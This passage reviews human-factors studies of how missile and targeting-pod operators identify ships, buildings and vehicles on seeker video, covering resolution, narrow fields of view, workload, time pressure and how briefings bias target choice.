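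Leachtenauer (2003), in *Resolution requirements and the Johnson criteria revisited*, reviewed many such experiments and, like the Army's researchers, found that look-alike targets were harder to tell apart. In one study of fighter aircraft, people confused the A-4 with the F-4 head-on because both have two engine intakes above the wing. Confusing these two aircraft accounted for 44 percent of the errors from the front but only 8 percent from the side. In another study, the number of lines needed to identify an aircraft from above ranged from 3 to 44.

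A ship's heading and wake also affect how easily people can identify it. *Ship Acquisition on Television* (Whitehurst, 1977) reports that these affected scores more than whether the simulated range was 8 or 16 km in its first experiment, in which eight people had to name one of four warships. In the next experiment, six people had to tell warships from merchant ships. Five of the six could do this at an average of 28.7 km when the ship was broadside, but only at 11.5 km when it was heading almost straight towards them. A wide wake on both sides of the ship cut the range from 26 km to 17 km, apparently because its glare made the ship harder to see. The 1980 study kept the heading at 30 degrees off the bow and does not mention a visible wake, so its ranges could be very different for a ship that turned or sped up.

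Two pictures with the same number of lines can also differ in sharpness. Decker (1974), in *Warship Discrimination With Electro-Optical Sensors*, showed people silhouettes of four warships and varied the sharpness of the television picture and the size of the ship separately. Viewers gave 40 percent more correct answers with the sharpest picture than with the most blurred, and 57 percent more with the largest images than with the smallest, which were half as long. Light ships on a grey background were somewhat easier to name than dark ones, whereas Whitehurst found that people recognised dark ships several kilometres farther away than light ones. The difference may be because Decker's silhouettes had no detail inside the outline, but designers can't draw a general rule from the two results about whether light or dark targets are easier to identify.

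### Simulated dives on buildings

A real seeker's picture changes as the missile approaches. Bruns and colleagues reproduced this change in their 1972 experiment at the Naval Missile Center by zooming a television camera towards model buildings. They recorded 160 simulated attacks, one for every combination of five building shapes, eight sites, two shades of paint and two directions of scan line. (The report's summary gives 120, but the method description and design table both give 160.) Each of the 16 observers watched 40 attacks, giving 640 results.

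Each attack began with the camera 55,000 feet from the ground along the line of sight. The camera hovered for 30 seconds and then dived for another 30 at about 275 knots. The only man-made object on the terrain was a single building somewhere in the picture. The observers found it in only six of the 640 attacks. The camera then went back to its starting height, pointed almost directly at the building, and dived to within 5,500 feet. This time the observers knew that the building was near the centre of the screen, and they found it every time.

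Bruns and colleagues acknowledged that they had stopped the first dive too early to test searching properly. It ended about 41,000 feet from the building, and even observers who knew where to look didn't usually see the building until they were less than half that far away. The six early detections therefore don't show that searching is hopeless, and the detection ranges apply only to an operator who already knows which part of the screen to watch.

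The reported figures imply that observers detected the building at an average of 18,000 to 20,000 feet and identified it at about four-fifths of that distance. The building was 9 scan lines high at detection and about 11 at identification. At 275 knots, the missile would cover the distance between the two points in about eight seconds.

The observers identified 69 percent of the buildings correctly, well below the Navy crews' 88 percent with ship images 10 lines high, although both groups chose among five possibilities. The buildings were plain boxes, which are harder to tell apart than a warship and a merchant ship.

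Larger buildings were visible from farther away but weren't much easier to identify correctly. The length of a building's diagonal on the screen explained 96 percent of the variation in identification range among buildings, but only about an eighth of the variation in accuracy. Higher contrast also increased range more than accuracy. An operator with a large, high-contrast target may therefore decide earlier without being much more accurate.

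Accuracy depended more on whether a building closely resembled one of the other four. Observers correctly identified the widest building in 116 of 128 attacks. They identified the tallest in only 56, and mistook it for the next tallest in 64. They mistook the next tallest for the tallest only ten times. Bruns and colleagues suspected that the briefing photographs differed slightly from the video in camera angle or in the buildings' colouring, so that one building looked larger in its photograph than on the screen. If so, a small difference between photograph and video was enough to make people choose the wrong building more often than the right one. An operator with an old photograph taken from another direction could face a much larger difference.

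In 87 attacks, the observer hadn't chosen a target by the end of the dive. Bruns and colleagues then asked for a guess, and 55 percent of these guesses were right, compared with 71 percent of the earlier choices. The target appeared largest at the end of the dive, but these were probably the hardest cases.

### Scores with more realistic scenes

Bruns and colleagues also compared three earlier experiments. People identified 98 percent of letters and numbers when the characters were ten scan lines high and covered 14 arcminutes at the eye. They identified about 84 percent of military vehicles of the same size and number of lines, and about 63 percent of real targets in their natural surroundings.

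The vehicle score comes from Erickson and Hemingway's *Image Identification on Television* (1970). They photographed nine model vehicles at an oblique angle, in strong light that cast shadows, and showed the pictures to nine men with better than normal eyesight. The men identified about 93 percent of the vehicles against foliage but only about 75 percent against sand, which averages to 84 percent. The lit parts of a vehicle were as bright as the sand, so part of its outline disappeared. A small tank was the easiest vehicle to identify against foliage and the second hardest against sand.

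Increasing the height of the vehicles from 10 to 15 lines made no significant difference. The men did better when they looked at the photographs directly instead of through the television system. At the same image size, their television scores were about 92 percent of their direct-viewing scores for foliage and 76 percent for sand. The television system lowered scores more when the scene was already difficult, so a designer who tested a seeker only against plain backgrounds would underestimate how much information it lost.

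The 63 percent score is from a 1970 experiment by Bruns and others. *Sensor-Aided Target Acquisition Simulation Studies* (Kuperman, 1980) lists its 32 targets, including trucks, bridges, river barges, oil tanks and gun positions. The experimenters zoomed in on reconnaissance photographs to imitate a missile's approach. Before each run, the observers saw a photograph with the target marked on it. They knew from the surroundings exactly where the target would appear on the screen, so they didn't have to search for it. They still missed or misidentified more than a third of the targets.

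The fall from 98 to 63 percent can't all be due to realism, because the experiments used different people and tasks, and everyone has had years of practice at reading letters. The foliage and sand results are better evidence, because the same men looked at the same vehicles and their scores fell by 18 percentage points when only the background changed.

### What the laboratory left out

Most experiments of this period used simplified scenes. Kuperman reviewed 35 laboratory studies for the US Air Force and found that only five used direct recordings of the real world. More than 40 percent used terrain models, and a fifth used still pictures. Flight tests were extremely expensive and gave researchers little control over conditions, and the sensor they wanted to study often did not exist yet.

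Several of these simplifications probably raised the scores. The Navy crews sat in a quiet room with nothing else to do, whereas an operator in an aircraft has to cope with vibration and possibly enemy fire. Whitehurst and Grossman said they did not know how stress and vibration would change the viewing time needed. Their crews also practiced for an hour before doing 90 trials with the same target ship, and a card with photographs of all 11 ships stayed in view. Each ship appeared on its own, so the crews did not have to find it first or keep track of which ships they had already inspected.

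Other simplifications made the task harder than a real attack. The model ships were shown without any context that could help the viewer. Bruns and colleagues gave the example of a dam, which a pilot can find from much farther away than its size and contrast would suggest, because the river widens behind it. A real operator might know a ship's position and course from radar, or have a report from another aircraft. The ship images also stayed the same size. In a real attack, an operator who was unsure at 26 km could keep watching until the missile reached 15 km, where the same ship would be 13 lines high instead of 7, if the missile could still turn towards it.

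It is harder to say whether the lack of consequences made the crews more or less willing to commit to an attack. In the laboratory, they lost nothing by declining. A pilot who has flown a long way through air defences, and won't get another chance, may be more willing to attack a doubtful target. But a wrong answer in the laboratory killed no one, which may have made some crew members bolder than they would be in combat.

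The target was present in every trial of both Navy studies, and this simplification probably inflated the crews' results more than any other. The crews knew that one of the five ships had to be the target, and neither study included decoys. In combat, the expected ship may have left the area, and committing to any ship would then be a mistake. The closest evidence on that situation comes from the trials in which the target appeared last, after four wrong ships. Averaged over all image sizes and viewing times, the crews committed to a wrong ship in 11 percent of those trials, compared with 1.7 percent when the target appeared first.

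## What does a narrow field of view hide?

The ships in the Navy's tests sat alone on a dark cloth, so a narrow view hid nothing useful from the crews. On land, the road a tank is on, or the column it belongs to, can show that it is the tank from the briefing, and a house or a friendly unit nearby may be a reason not to fire. A camera that magnifies a tank enough to show its details leaves most of these surroundings out of the picture.

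Drone researchers call a narrow field of view the "soda straw" view. Critics of the infrared Maverick similarly complained in 1983 that it was like looking through a drinking straw. Drury, Richer and colleagues watched drone crews in military exercises and concluded that the crews' screens lacked critical information about context (*Comparing Situation Awareness for Two Unmanned Aerial Vehicle Human Interface Approaches*, 2006). Terwilliger describes the missing part as peripheral vision (*Effects of Visual Interaction Methods on Simulated Unmanned Aircraft Operator Situational Awareness*, 2012). A person standing in a field can notice a truck coming from the side without looking for it, but a drone operator has to turn the camera towards the truck and may have no reason to do so.

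### How much ground fits in the picture

The width of the scene is roughly the range multiplied by the field of view in radians. At 5.5 km, the infrared Maverick's two views are therefore about 290 and 145 metres wide. If the target is in the centre of the narrower view, anything more than 72 metres to its left or right is off the screen. The pilot wouldn't see a friendly patrol 100 metres to one side, or the crossroads meant to serve as a landmark.

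People and vehicles can also arrive after the lock. A missile averaging 250 metres per second would take 22 seconds to fly 5.5 km. A truck driving at 50 km/h covers about 300 metres in that time, so it could start well outside both views and reach the target before the missile did.

From a low aircraft, the picture covers much more ground from front to back than from side to side. At a height of 2,500 feet, a square 1.5-degree picture centred on a target 5.5 km away covers about a kilometre of flat ground in depth. The low angle compresses that kilometre into the same length on the screen as the 145 metres from left to right. A vehicle 100 metres behind the target would appear above it by less than a tenth of the picture's height, so the pilot might think the two were side by side.

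Magnification can also remove evidence that a pilot uses to judge a target. Major Nicolai, the A-10 pilot, said he judged tanks partly by how they stood in relation to each other. At 5.5 km, the 3-degree picture fits six tanks standing 50 metres apart in a line across the view, and the 1.5-degree picture fits three. The imaginary 250-line seeker from the earlier example would need a half-degree view to give an even chance of identifying a tank's model at that range, and that view would fit only one tank.

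A sharper sensor could in principle capture the details and the surroundings at once. *Adding Context to Full-Motion Video for Improved Surveillance and Situational Awareness*, a trade article in Mobility Engineering, mentions wide-area sensors as one option. The imaginary seeker would need about 3,000 resolved lines instead of 250 to show the same detail across 6 degrees as across half a degree.

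But a pilot couldn't see all of those lines at once. If a pilot in a shaking aircraft can only separate lines at least 2.5 arcminutes apart, a screen showing 3,000 of them from the usual distance of 28 inches would have to be about five feet wide and curve around the pilot's head. On a cockpit screen, the pilot would have to enlarge part of the picture to see the details. A second window could keep the wide view visible, but it would leave less room for the enlarged picture.

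### Matching the screen to a map

An operator can see an object clearly and still not know where it is. Drury and colleagues tested this with 12 people from a technology company, only two of whom had piloted an aircraft. The participants watched simulated video from a drone searching for lost hunters in orange jackets, and marked each hunter they saw on a paper map. They did this once with plain video and once with video set into a computer-generated picture of the surrounding terrain. The drone flew itself, so they only had to watch the screen and mark the map.

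The average error on a map about 250 mm wide was 66 mm with plain video and 54 mm with the terrain shown around the video. The improvement was statistically significant, but the error was still more than a fifth of the map's width. Seven people did clearly better with the terrain and four did worse.

These averages include a penalty of 125 mm for every hunter a participant didn't mark. Participants often left a hunter off the map because they weren't sure where the mark should go, and one person marked no hunters with plain video. On a seven-point scale, the group rated how well they knew where the drone was relative to the hunters at 2.7 with plain video and 3.9 with the terrain.

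The experiment did not involve weapons, and trained crews would probably do better. But a weapon operator has to solve the same problem before deciding that the vehicle on the screen is the one in the briefing. Stored terrain can show the hills and other landmarks outside the camera's view, but not a patrol or a family that has arrived since the map was made.

Part of the difficulty is that a map and a camera usually face different ways. Suppose a map with north at the top shows a target on the north side of an east-west road. If the aircraft is flying south with its camera pointing left, east is at the top of the screen. The road now runs up the screen instead of across it, and the target is to its left. When the camera or the aircraft turns, the operator has to work this out again. A narrow view makes this harder because it may show only one stretch of road, with nothing to distinguish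 that stretch from any other.

Rabe and Hansman (2016) studied this problem in four simulator experiments at MIT with 80 people in total, reported in *Understanding the Effect of Cognitive Reference Frames on Unmanned Aircraft Operations*. The tasks included finding a target, working out which way a picture faced, following a target with the camera and keeping a drone on its flight path. A drone crew normally does these things with a north-up map, a forward view from the aircraft and the camera's view. The Air Force, which paid for the research, uses at least two people for the job, and Rabe and Hansman wanted to know whether better displays could let one person do it.

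Turning the displays to face the same way helped people get their bearings and find targets faster. The usual aid, a north arrow on the video, helped only when the task was to work out which way the picture faced. It made no significant difference to how quickly people found a target, probably because an arrow shows operators how far to turn the map in their heads, but they still have to turn it and then match the roads and buildings.

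### Wide and narrow views in an F-16 simulator

The US Air Force wanted to know how wide the search view and the checking view should be in a new daytime targeting pod for the F-16. General Dynamics' *F-16 Advanced Electro-Optical Pod Field-of-View Simulation Study* (1978) compares three pairs of views. Two combine a 6-degree search view with a checking view of either 1.5 or 0.86 degrees, and the third combines a 3-degree search view with the 0.86-degree checking view.

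The pilots sat in a mock-up of the cockpit while two cameras moved over an 80-foot model of the West German countryside, one supplying the view through the windscreen and the other the pod's picture. In most runs, the pilots flew in at 500 feet and 540 knots, climbed to find the target, locked the pod onto it and released a laser-guided weapon. The experimenters couldn't simulate haze, so in runs with a known target position they kept the pod's picture switched off until the aircraft was within a set distance of the target. For the bomb attacks, this was 3, 4.5 or 6 nautical miles (5.6, 8.3 or 11.1 km).

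Eight pilots took part, but only six finished because the simulator broke down. None had flown an F-16 before. Each of the six flew 27 runs in each of three experiments, nine with each pair of views. In the first experiment, they dropped bombs on fixed targets such as bridges and hangars. In the second, they fired a laser-guided version of the Maverick at armoured vehicles, bunkers and similar targets. In the third, they looked for armoured vehicles without coordinates and attacked them with a short-range missile.

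The pilots clearly preferred the 6 and 1.5-degree pair. On a scale from 0 to 10, they rated its workload at 4.4, compared with 5.2 for the 6 and 0.86-degree pair and 7.3 for the 3 and 0.86-degree pair. With either pair that had a 6-degree view, they rated searching the easiest part of the attack and checking the target the hardest. With the 3-degree view, the order reversed. In the bomb and Maverick experiments, they also locked on faster and moved the pod or changed its view fewer times with the 6 and 1.5-degree pair.

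The preferred pair didn't lead to significantly more successful attacks. General Dynamics thought this was most likely because there were so few pilots and they differed so much in skill. The study therefore gives good evidence that the pair made the work easier, but doesn't show whether it improved the results.

The 0.86-degree views also had an unfair disadvantage, because their lens gave a less clear picture than the 1.5-degree one. The Air Force had wanted a 1-degree view, but the first attempt to produce one gave an unusable picture. Martin Marietta, which owned the simulator, then made a new lens, but its view was slightly too narrow. General Dynamics admitted that it could not tell how much the lens had biased the results. Any difference between the two pairs with a 6-degree view may therefore be partly due to lens quality.

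The table shows General Dynamics' conclusions about each view, with its width at 5.5 km added.

| Field of view | Width at 5.5 km | Searching for a target | Checking the target |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6° | 576 m | Excellent at all ranges | Good for large fixed targets at medium and close range, but only at close range for vehicles |
| 3° | 288 m | Too narrow at the ranges simulated | Good at all ranges |
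| 1.5° | 144 m | Too narrow at all ranges | Excellent at all ranges |
| 0.86° | 83 m | Too narrow | Unclear because of the poor lens |

The infrared Maverick has only the 3-degree and 1.5-degree views, both of which General Dynamics considered too narrow for searching. This suggests that a Maverick pilot needs to know where the target is before looking at the screen. However, the simulated pod used daylight television, and a hot vehicle may stand out more in an infrared picture.

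A view can also be too narrow for a large target. General Dynamics found that the 1.5-degree view was good for locking onto vehicles at all ranges, but good for locking onto large fixed targets only at medium and long range. Close to a bridge, for example, the pilot may see a piece of roadway or a pier and not know which part of the bridge it is.

A narrower search view was sometimes more useful. In the two longest-range versions of the Maverick attack, pilots launched from significantly farther away with the 3 and 0.86-degree pair than with the 6 and 0.86-degree pair. A vehicle looks twice as large in a 3-degree view as in a 6-degree one, so they may have been able to check it without switching to the poor 0.86-degree lens. With the 3 and 0.86-degree pair, they used the narrower view in most runs from the longest range, 37.5 percent from the middle range and none from the shortest. A moderately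 narrow view may be a good compromise for a pilot who already knows roughly where to look.

### When the coordinates are slightly wrong

Even a pilot who has a target's coordinates may have to search for it, because the navigation system can drift and the target's position may be uncertain. To imitate these errors in the simulator, the experimenters moved the coordinates of each briefed target 1,000 feet (305 metres) in a random direction.

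At 6 nautical miles, the edge of a 6-degree picture is about 580 metres from the centre. If the error is to one side, the target is still in view when the pod first points at the coordinates. The edge of a 3-degree picture is only 290 metres from the centre, so the same error puts the target just off the screen. The same happens with the 6-degree picture at 3 nautical miles, where its edge is also about 290 metres from the centre. As the aircraft gets closer, the target appears larger but the picture covers less ground, so the pilot is more likely to be looking beside it.

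Switching to the narrow view too early has a similar effect. Going from 6 degrees to 1.5 keeps only the middle sixteenth of the picture. A pilot who hasn't centred the target first will lose it, and may then mistake a similar object for it.

A slightly wrong target position is most dangerous when several similar objects are nearby. If it points the seeker at a tank 300 metres from the intended one, the pilot sees a tank where the briefing said one would be. The landmark that would have revealed the mistake may be outside the picture.

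### Pods, controllers and coordinates

Supporters of narrow seekers can reply that the seeker isn't meant to show the target's surroundings. A targeting pod can search a wider area, a controller can describe the target by radio, and coordinates can point the seeker at the right place. The pilot then needs the seeker only to find and lock onto an object that someone has already chosen.

This is a good answer when the help is available. In General Dynamics' bomb experiment, pilots had approximate coordinates and attacked successfully in 100 of 162 runs. In the experiment without coordinates, pilots failed even to lock onto the correct target in 78 of 162 runs. The targets were different, so coordinates can't explain the whole gap. But in 61 of the 78 failures, the pilot didn't find the target area through the windscreen in time to use the pod. The windscreen view was a 500-line black-and-white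 television picture, so pilots in a real aircraft might have found the area more often.

A controller or a ground unit can supply information that no camera shows, such as where friendly troops are. The U.S. Air Force's *Targeting pods enhance battlefield awareness* describes crews over Iraq who used their pods to watch the ground and spoke directly with ground units most of the time. A major quoted in the article said this helped the crews better understand what the units were looking for. During a mortar attack on Balad Air Base, the base's defence centre called in two F-15Es carrying infrared and other sensors. The article is the Air Force's account of its own success, but it makes sense that a crew talking to people on the ground would know more than one with only a screen.

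A second aircraft can also help. Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Eyes of the Fighter* describes pairs of fighters that inspected Iraqi pipelines, power lines and roads after the 2003 invasion. One pilot flew low and watched the ground through the pod while the other stayed higher and looked out for other aircraft. This protected against a collision while the low pilot concentrated on the screen, but that pilot might still not know what was on the ground outside the pod's picture.

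Pods also have blind spots. In General Dynamics' bomb experiment, the simulated pod was on the lower right side of the aircraft's air intake and had to keep its laser on the target after the bomb's release. It lost its view 90 times, in 73 of the 162 runs, because the aircraft or its weapons got in the way or because it couldn't turn any farther. Most interruptions were too brief to matter, but 12 attacks failed because the interruption lasted more than a second.

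### When the help was missing

Many American aircraft in the 1991 Gulf War had no targeting pod or similar system. GAO's *Naval Aviation* (1993) found that only about a third of the 174 Navy and Marine Corps F/A-18s had an infrared targeting system. Cost was the main reason. The Navy needed one system for every two aircraft, but in 1983 its secretary ordered one for every three. Pilots told GAO that the shortage had also kept them from training with the system regularly.

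Squadrons tried to give the infrared system to at least one aircraft in each pair, usually the leader. The second pilot either dropped bombs when the leader did or aimed at the flashes from the leader's bombs. The second pilot knew where the leader had attacked but often couldn't check what the leader had seen. If the leader had chosen the wrong vehicle, the second pilot would probably attack the same place. According to Navy reports written after the missions, targets were harder to find and bombing was less accurate without the infrared systems.

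None of the Marines' 86 AV-8B attack jets or 50 AH-1W attack helicopters had an infrared targeting system. At night, a controller on the ground or in another aircraft directed the AV-8B pilot to the target, and the pilot used flares or marking rockets to see it. AH-1W crews fired about 150 laser-guided Hellfire missiles at targets that ground troops or other helicopters marked with a laser. In these attacks, someone outside the aircraft that fired the weapon had much of the knowledge about the target.

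Air Force pilots often had no better equipment. GAO counted 136 A-10s and 251 F-16s in the war, and none had both an infrared targeting system and a laser designator. For an A-10 pilot carrying infrared Mavericks at night, the missile's seeker could provide the best available view of the ground. The pilot would then have to search with the 3-degree and 1.5-degree views that General Dynamics had thought too narrow for that.

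After the war, the Navy doubled its requirement to two infrared systems for every three F/A-18s. More pods could solve only part of the problem, because someone still has to know where to point them. In its wider review of the air campaign, GAO found that the Defense Department had failed to gather intelligence on the existence or location of some critical targets, so it had no coordinates for them to give pilots.

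## How do time pressure and cockpit workload affect the choice?

Even a pilot who points the seeker at the right place may have only seconds to judge what it shows. With the imaginary 250-line seeker from the earlier example, an operator could nearly always detect a tank from 5.5 km away, but would have to come within 1.8 km for an even chance of identifying its model. An aircraft flying at 540 knots, the speed in the F-16 pod study, gets from the first range to the second in about 13 seconds. At 300 knots, a more typical speed for an A-10, it takes about 24 seconds.

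If checking one vehicle takes four seconds and moving the seeker to the next takes two, the pilot of the faster aircraft could check two vehicles in the time available, and the pilot of the slower one could check four. Checking a column of nine tanks would take 52 seconds, during which the slower aircraft would fly eight kilometres. These figures are optimistic, because the four seconds come from Navy crews looking at model ships in a quiet room.

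The time is usually shorter still, because missiles are meant to be fired from a distance. A pilot who first sees the target at 8 km and wants to launch at 6.3 km has 11 seconds at 300 knots and 6 seconds at 540 knots.

### Two or three ships out of five

Whitehurst and Grossman summarise Ronald Erickson's 1979 analysis of an operator who steers an anti-ship missile by its seeker video towards five widely separated ships. The operator has to inspect the ships and choose one before it is too late to attack. Erickson assumed that each inspection took three, four or five seconds, and found that in many cases the operator could identify only two or three of the five ships in time. He concluded that a "surgical" strike on one chosen ship was not possible under those conditions.

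If the wanted ship is equally likely to be anywhere in the inspection order, an operator who inspects two or three of the five ships will see it in 40 to 60 percent of attacks. In the others, the operator has to give up the attack, settle for a ship that doesn't quite match, or guess at an uninspected one. Looking longer at each ship would make each judgement more reliable but leave time for fewer ships.

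The operator doesn't always have to inspect all five ships, though. Whitehurst and Grossman found in their own experiment that crews gained little from seeing the whole group before they answered, so an operator can commit as soon as the right ship appears. A radar track or a report of the ship's place in the formation could help a great deal by letting the operator inspect the most likely ship first.

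The experiment broadly supported Erickson's four-second figure, but it did not test the rest of the analysis, such as how far apart the ships were.

### Flying while looking at the screen

The Navy crews could safely stare at the screen for four seconds. An aircraft flying at 480 knots and 300 feet, and descending at five degrees, will hit flat ground in just over four seconds. A pilot flying by hand has to keep looking up, and then has to find the target again each time he or she looks back at the screen.

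In 1980 the US Air Force set up a group to study pilot workload in night attacks, after the head of its development command became concerned that workload would decide whether the attacks succeeded. Martin and Curtice (1982), in *Night Attack Workload Steering Group*, report that pilots strongly wanted to spend less time looking down into the cockpit. Flight tests and pilot surveys also indicated that a lone pilot flying below 500 feet at night needed automatic terrain following, but the night equipment then planned for the A-10 had only manual terrain following.

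The pilot also has to correct the navigation system, listen to the radio, watch for missiles and gunfire, and adjust the infrared picture. A bad adjustment can hide the target's details. Martin and Curtice note that people usually set the contrast too high, which turns the darker parts solid black. They also warn that pilots have little experience of how things look in infrared. Some time after sunset, and again after sunrise, a target that was warmer than the ground can become cooler, so a shape the pilot remembers as bright may now be dark.

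One of the studies Martin and Curtice review, published in 1979, simulated night attacks by a single-seat A-10. The pilots used guns, bombs and infrared Mavericks. The Maverick attacks had the highest workload and the lowest success rate. In their summary, Martin and Curtice link the lower success rate to the workload, but they add that the pilots were still improving when the test ended and needed more practice. More training might therefore have closed some of the gap.

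The same pilots tried five arrangements of sensors and displays. The one that showed the ground only on a screen inside the cockpit was unacceptable, judged by both their opinions and their results. They preferred two pictures, a wide one on the transparent head-up display for flying and a sharper one on a screen below it for targets. There was too little data to rank the other four by performance.

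### One seat or two

One way to reduce the workload is to add a second person. Fairchild, which made the A-10, sponsored a two-seat version for night and bad weather and presented it in *Development and Flight Test of a Two-Place Night/Adverse Weather A-10* (1979). The Air Force's tests of that aircraft helped lead to the workload group.

A 1977 simulation that Martin and Curtice review gives some evidence of how flying affects the search for targets. Pilots of the single-seat A-7 flew the simulator while detecting and classifying targets. The experimenters then repeated the test with F-4 weapon system officers, who operate the sensors from the back seat, while a simulated pilot flew. The A-7 pilots generally did best with two pictures, one from a sensor fixed to the aircraft and one from a sensor they could turn. The officers did no better with the fixed sensor's picture than without it.

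This is probably because the pilots needed the fixed picture to fly the aircraft, which left the movable sensor free for the target. The summary doesn't compare the two groups' scores, so it can't show how many more targets a person finds when someone else is flying.

Two-person crews can also be very busy. During a 105-mission test of the Pave Tack pod and guided weapons on the F-111F, the weapon system officer was almost completely occupied with watching and adjusting the video while finding and tracking targets. The pilot had to take over jobs they had previously shared, including electronic defences and monitoring the engines. In a similar test on the F-4, the weapon system officers had little opportunity to check the aircraft's height, speed or position, and they accidentally switched on other equipment because the controls were awkwardly placed. The second crew member gave the target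 more attention, but the pilot lost their help in monitoring everything else.

The F-111F tests also showed that crews neglected more urgent tasks when they stared at the video before the target was close enough to see. Crews therefore had to work out before the flight when to switch from the radar to the video, based on the target's size and temperature and the surrounding terrain.

Montecalvo, Rolek and colleagues (1994), in *Integrated Mission Precision Attack Cockpit Technology (IMPACT)*, more directly compared single-seat and two-seat cockpits. Four Air Force pilots flew simulated night attacks on a mobile Scud missile launcher, using laser-guided bombs. An experimenter did the back-seat officer's work in the two-seat F-15E, while the pilot did everything in an imaginary single-seat version. Each pilot completed 15 recorded runs, including some in which they only flew or only used the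 screens.

The pilots rated their time pressure, mental effort and stress on three-point scales, which the researchers combined into a workload score from 0 to 100. Overall scores for the one-seat and two-seat cockpits did not differ significantly. When the pilots compared the cockpits task by task at the end, they rated finding the target and using the weapon as significantly harder alone, but the difference for changing the flight plan was not significant.

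These results are compatible, because an overall score for a mission can hide a few difficult moments. However, only four pilots took part, and the second comparison relied partly on imagining an aircraft that did not exist. The exercise also couldn't show whether pilots working alone would choose the wrong vehicle, because the cockpit screens showed prepared still pictures that the experimenter changed according to a script.

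The most demanding event in the exercise was an attack by a surface-to-air missile. The pilots rated their stress close to the maximum, and their time pressure and mental effort noticeably lower. The ratings followed the same pattern even for an imaginary advanced cockpit with better sensors and displays, so Montecalvo and colleagues doubted that displays alone could reduce the stress much. A pilot may have to judge a shape on the screen soon after such an attack, or while expecting one.

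### Faster ways to aim

Another way to save time is to let the pilot aim the seeker by looking at the target. In *Comparison of head-steered and aircraft-fixed infrared imagery*, Osgood, Meador and Wells (1995) tested this in a simulator with eight experienced fighter pilots who had used the Maverick. On each night mission, the pilots flew low and fired five Mavericks at ground vehicles. They aimed using either a head-up display, where the infrared picture pointed where the aircraft pointed, or a helmet display, where it turned with the pilot's head.

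The table shows the averages when the pilots locked and launched one missile at a time.

| | Head-up display | Helmet display |
|---|---|---|
| Time between launches | 17.1 s | 14.6 s |
| Launch range | 6.24 km | 6.33 km |
| Launch height | 1,603 ft | 1,739 ft |

The helmet display saved 2.5 seconds per launch, about 15 percent, but barely changed the range. The pilots also looked farther to the side when searching and locking on, so they used more of the area the seeker could cover. The study's abstract gives no figures for how often they locked onto the right vehicle.

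In principle, a pilot could use the 2.5 seconds to examine the target for longer. These pilots fired sooner instead, which is sensible if someone might be shooting at them. But aiming faster does not make the picture clearer, and at 6.3 km the hypothetical 250-line seeker would give only about a 15 percent chance of recognising a tank as a tank and a 3 percent chance of identifying the model.

A helmet display does not remove the work of interpreting the picture either. Hart and Brickner, of NASA's Ames Research Center, report that helicopter pilots who use infrared helmet displays at night have a high visual and mental workload. *Cognitive Issues Related to Advanced Cockpit Displays* (Lohrenz, 2003) describes a related problem with head-up displays called attentional tunnelling, in which pilots pay attention to the symbols on the display at the expense of the view behind them.

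A pilot can also recognise a target and still lose it. *The Role Of Simulation In The Test And Evaluation* (Henry, 2005) describes this problem with SLAM ER, a US Navy missile that sends infrared video to a pilot in an F/A-18. Henry was the test pilot for most of the trials. Against a moving ship, the pilot had to track it with the aircraft's sensors, send its new positions to the missile, maintain the radio link, find the ship in the video, stop the seeker from scanning, mark the ship and keep correcting the mark until impact.

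The seeker swept from side to side because the ship might have moved since the last report, and stopping it on the ship was harder than expected. The pilot had to recognise the ship and press a switch, and by the time the command reached the missile, the ship was usually out of the picture. The pilot then had to move the seeker back in steps, which used up the last seconds of the flight and sometimes caused a miss.

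Setting the seeker to scan a smaller area reduced the workload to a level that pilots accepted in later flights. The missile's default setting allowed for an error of 6,250 feet in the ship's reported position, so the seeker scanned out to 5.3 degrees. With the error set to 2,000 feet, it scanned out to only 2.7 degrees in the same time, so the picture moved about half as fast. This only works if the reported position is that accurate, because a ship outside the smaller scan would never appear on the screen.

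The Navy had not found the problem in its simulators because none reproduced both the missile and a pilot's workload realistically. The simulators helped find the new setting only after pilots had the problem in flight. The simulator tests from 1994 and 1995 may have missed similar problems, especially ones that appear only when several small delays add up.

### Does a busy pilot make more mistakes?

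The cockpit studies provide little direct evidence that hurried, overloaded pilots choose the wrong target more often, though it seems obvious that they would. Osgood and colleagues published results on speed and position, and Montecalvo and colleagues measured workload and flying accuracy. Henry's team recorded the range at which pilots said they had identified a target, which shows when they felt ready to decide. The 1977 simulation did score how well people classified targets, but Martin and Curtice's summary uses the scores only to rank the displays.

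Ratings and success rates can also fail to show a change in how carefully people decide. Martin and Curtice note that people under a heavier workload often keep up their performance by changing their method, such as by lowering their standards or skipping fine detail. A pilot could launch every missile on time by checking each target less thoroughly, and the mistakes would appear only if someone compared the targets hit with the targets intended.

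The Navy's ship experiment is better evidence, because the experimenters knew which ship was the target. When the crews had two seconds to look at each ship instead of four, the share of attacks made on the wrong ship rose from 9 to 16 percent. This was mainly because correct attacks fell from 187 to 128, while wrong ones rose only from 19 to 25. The crews mostly responded to having less time by not attacking, which a pilot in combat may be less willing to do.

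### When the picture fits the briefing

A pilot with little time relies more on the briefing. In the 1994 exercise, a command aircraft told the pilot that someone had seen a Scud launcher on a major bridge ten minutes earlier. The launcher is an eight-wheeled vehicle that looks like an articulated lorry. A pilot who arrives at 550 knots and sees a long, blurred vehicle on the bridge would naturally take it for a launcher. But lorries also use major bridges, and a launcher travelling at 50 km/h would be eight kilometres away after ten minutes.

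There is nothing irrational about using the briefing. The correct way to combine it with the picture is Bayes' rule:

odds after looking = odds before looking × strength of the picture

The picture's strength as evidence is how many times more likely a launcher is than a lorry to produce the shape it shows. Suppose that ratio is two. If the briefing justifies odds of nine to one that the vehicle on the bridge is the launcher, the picture raises them to 18 to one, or 95 percent. If the report is old and the true odds are only one to four, the same picture raises them to one to two, or 33 percent, but a pilot who trusts the report will still feel 95 percent sure.

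A good briefing makes correct answers more likely. It helped the Navy crews, who could pick out an expected ship from much less detail than people need to name an unknown one. With a poor picture and a few seconds to look, pilots may be able to choose correctly only if they know what to look for. When the briefing is right, telling pilots less so that they judge the picture with an open mind would probably cause more mistakes than it prevented.

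The ship experiment also allows an estimate of how wrong briefings would affect accuracy. With the expected ship always present, 88 percent of the crews' attacks were right. If the Navy had added an equal number of trials without that ship, and the crews had attacked a wrong ship in 11 percent of them, only about 73 percent of all their attacks would have been right, even with the same crews and picture quality. The 11 percent is how often they attacked a wrong ship when the expected one came last. This estimate is rough because crews who knew that the ship might be missing could have been more careful.

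It also doesn't prove that expectation changed what the crews saw. The Navy experiment did not test this directly. A direct test would give some crews a true briefing and others a false one, show them the same pictures, and count how often each group attacked the wrong object.

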